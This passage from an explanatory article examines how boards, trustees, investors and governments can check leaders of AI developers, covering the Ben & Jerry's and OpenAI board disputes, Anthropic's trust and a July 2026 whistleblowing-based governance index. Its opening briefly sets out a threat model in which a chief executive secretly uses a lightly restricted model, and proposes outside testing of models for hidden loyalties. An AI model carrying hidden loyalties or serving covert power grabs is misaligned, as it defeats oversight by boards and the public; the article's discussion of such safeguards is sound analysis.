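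Governments can also intervene. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a related model, Fable 5, within days of its public release in June 2026. Officials would find it harder to stop a chief executive who used a model secretly inside the company, because they might not know about it.

The four premises don't all hold today and may never do so. But the third could become true at a single company without outsiders noticing, and the precautions take fairly little effort. A developer could require several people to approve access to its least restricted models, let directors inspect the records, and have outsiders test for hidden loyalties. These measures would be most useful at companies whose founders have permanent votes, because employees there might lose their ability to resist long before shareholders gained the power to dismiss anyone.

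### What if the people who can remove a leader are the problem?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave power over their boards to people who are supposed to care about more than profit. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians", because the guardians choose their own successors and can override investors. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

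Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't replace them. The arrangement worked without a public dispute for about two decades.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the board and Unilever ended up in court. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter call the danger of failing both investors and the mission "Ben &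 Jerry's risk".

They count Altman's 2023 dismissal as the second case, because it put the interests of OpenAI's investors at risk and may have made the company less safe. Some of its more safety-minded researchers left afterwards.

The paper relies on only two cases, and their lesson is less clear than it suggests. Both sets of guardians failed because somebody else could defeat them. Unilever still controlled Ben & Jerry's operations, and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. The guardians may have had too little power for what they were trying to do, rather than too much. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would be safer today if the board had never acted. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

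At OpenAI, investors still can't remove the Foundation's directors, and the Group's directors must ignore profit on safety issues. Fried and Reiter don't expect another crisis soon. The current directors probably got their seats partly because they seemed unlikely to repeat the 2023 crisis, and holding OpenAI back would achieve less now that competitors have caught up. The risk grows over the longer term because nobody knows who will choose the directors in 20 years. OpenAI's two-thirds rule reduces the chance of a hasty dismissal but also makes it easier for directors to do too little.

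In May 2026, Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic had reduced the risk with a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders end the trust's power. This threat should discourage trustees from doing anything extreme. But it also weakens the mission, because trustees would face the same threat for making a decision that was right but costly.

Fried and Reiter reply that investors probably wouldn't use the switch when humanity was really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism. This seems too optimistic. People would probably disagree about the danger at the time, and investors who stood to lose billions would have a strong reason to doubt it.

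Anthropic's listing in November changed who can overrule the trust. That power now seems to belong to the founders and employees acting together, which weakens the paper's argument. The power protects investors from reckless trustees when investors hold it, but when the founders hold it, it could protect Amodei from trustees who had good reason to dismiss him.

A better way to remove bad guardians would give the decision to someone with no shares or job at stake. For example, a court could remove a trustee for dishonesty or incapacity, but not for making an unpopular decision. Fixed terms would also help if they were agreed at the start. Ben & Jerry's new owner instead imposed a nine-year limit in the middle of the dispute, in December 2025, which disqualified the board's chair and two other directors. They are challenging it in court.

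### How outsiders grade the developers' governance

Boards and trustees can dismiss a chief executive for hiding a danger only if they find out about it, and employees will often know first. Whistleblowing therefore makes up much of the governance grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The grade rests on four criteria:

- whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit
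- how much of its whistleblowing policy is public
- how good that policy is
- how the company has treated employees who raised concerns

Reviewers from a panel of seven experts weighed the criteria as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It separately scored each whistleblowing policy out of ten, giving zero where it had no information. Part of that score depends on whether staff can report senior executives through a separate channel, such as a direct line to a board committee.

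| Developer | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy | Channel for reporting executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | 10 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 0 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.5 | 0 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | 0 |
| Zhipu | F | 0.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | 0 |

These grades don't rank how easy each chief executive is to remove. In their notes on legal structure, the reviewers describe Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Zhipu and DeepSeek only as for-profit companies and don't mention who holds the votes. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before SpaceX adopted the clause that protects Musk and before Anthropic's founders received their special share. Microsoft and Amazon are not in the index.

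The last column may be the most useful for judging whether a board could act in time. Anthropic has the best governance grade but scored zero in that column. An employee who thought Amodei was hiding a danger could report it through Anthropic's ordinary channels, but the institute found no separate way to reach the directors who could dismiss him.
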